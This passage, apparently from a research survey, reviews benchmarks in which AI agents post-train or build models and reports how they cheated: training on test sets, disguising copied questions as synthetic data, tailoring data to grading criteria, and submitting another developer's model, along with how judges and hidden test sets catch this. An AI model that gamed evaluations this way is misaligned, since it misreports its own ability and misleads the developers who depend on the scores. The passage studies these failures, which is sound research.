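$$s^* = \arg\max_s \; \mathcal{E}(\theta_s),$$

where $s$ is a recipe of data and training steps, $\theta_s$ is the model it produces, and $\mathcal{E}$ is the test score. The agent can afford to try only a few recipes, and it returns the best model it found. This is the student-based objective from the first section, with a comparison in place of a gradient. The agent's own weights stay fixed throughout.

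Agents have improved at this quickly. In the March 2026 results, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2% across seven tests and four base models. Without the agent's training, those models scored 7.5%, and the versions released by their developers scored 51.1%. TrainExplorer, which uses a team of agents that changes one part of the recipe at a time, later reached 39.0% with GLM-5.2. The same language model scored 31.7% in a standard coding tool.

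The rules of PostTrainBench forbid training on the test questions or submitting a different model. A language model checks each run's code and data, and any run it flags gets the untrained model's score. Rank and colleagues report 23 flags for contaminated training data across five agents. Some agents loaded the test set directly. MiniMax M2.5 repeated all 448 questions of a science test ten times in its training data and wrote in a code comment that the aim was to overfit. Others copied test questions into data that they labelled synthetic, and in one case Opus 4.6 renamed the functions in copied programming problems but left the rest unchanged.

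A less obvious method, fitting the training data to the test, is closer to what a teacher with a student-based reward might learn. Opus 4.6 looked up which questions its student had failed on a function-calling test, then wrote training examples aimed at those failures. Kimi K2.5 read the grading criteria of a medical test and wrote data to match. Good human tutors also work on a pupil's mistakes, but these models took their targets from the final test, so a higher score is weak evidence of how the student would do on other questions.

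In one run, after several failed attempts at training, Kimi K2.5 broke the rules without touching the test by submitting the developer's finished model instead of its own.

Rank and colleagues suggest that more capable agents cheat more, because the top scorer, Opus 4.6, also had the most flags, 12 in 84 runs. Their results don't fit this well, since Gemini 3.1 Pro came second with 21.6% and had no flags. The judge may also have missed some cheating or flagged innocent runs, so the counts are only a rough guide.

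The student's score never changed these agents' weights, so it did not train them to cheat during the test. They were told to raise the score, and any habits they brought came from earlier training. But if a developer used such scores to train agents or choose between them, the penalty for a flagged run would matter. Suppose an honest run scores 25%, a contaminated one scores 60%, and a flagged one gets 7.5%. Contamination would then raise the average score unless the judge caught at least two thirds of the contaminated runs.

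A more direct check is to test on data the agent can't see. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave seven agents three small prediction tasks in which a planted shortcut raises the public score but fails on a hidden set. In one task, the same devices or users appear in both the training data and the public test, so a model can look up their values instead of predicting them. The agents were building ordinary statistical models rather than teaching, but they were scored on a model they had trained.

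Judges classed 57.1% of the runs as cheating, and the hidden scores support this. On the two tasks scored by prediction error, the typical gap between public and hidden error was 1.005 in runs classed as cheating and 0.012 in the others. A rule in the prompt against relying on such shortcuts lowered the cheating rate by only 6.2 points. The problem may have persisted partly because the agent still had only the number it was told to raise to guide its choices.

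A system can also be selected by how other models perform on data it writes, even if no model trains on that data. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, had an agent write benchmarks, which two other solvers then attempted, one of them the same model as the writer. Each new version started from the accepted version on which the solvers had done worst. This reverses the usual student-based score, and the easy way to score well is to write impossible questions. The researchers therefore required the agent's own reference solution to score at least 0.9, and had a language model check each benchmark for validity.

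A third solver, whose results never reached the writer, served as a check on whether the questions were hard in general or only for the models in the loop. On a benchmark about judging replies to peer reviewers, made with detailed human direction, the writer's own model scored 43.5 out of 100 and the outside solver scored 39.1, so the questions were not fitted only to the models used in selection. Without any human direction, the two scored 90 and 80 on a benchmark that the agent had chosen itself. But each benchmark had just ten tasks, and the model that wrote the questions also judged their validity, so a flaw it failed to recognise could have survived every round.
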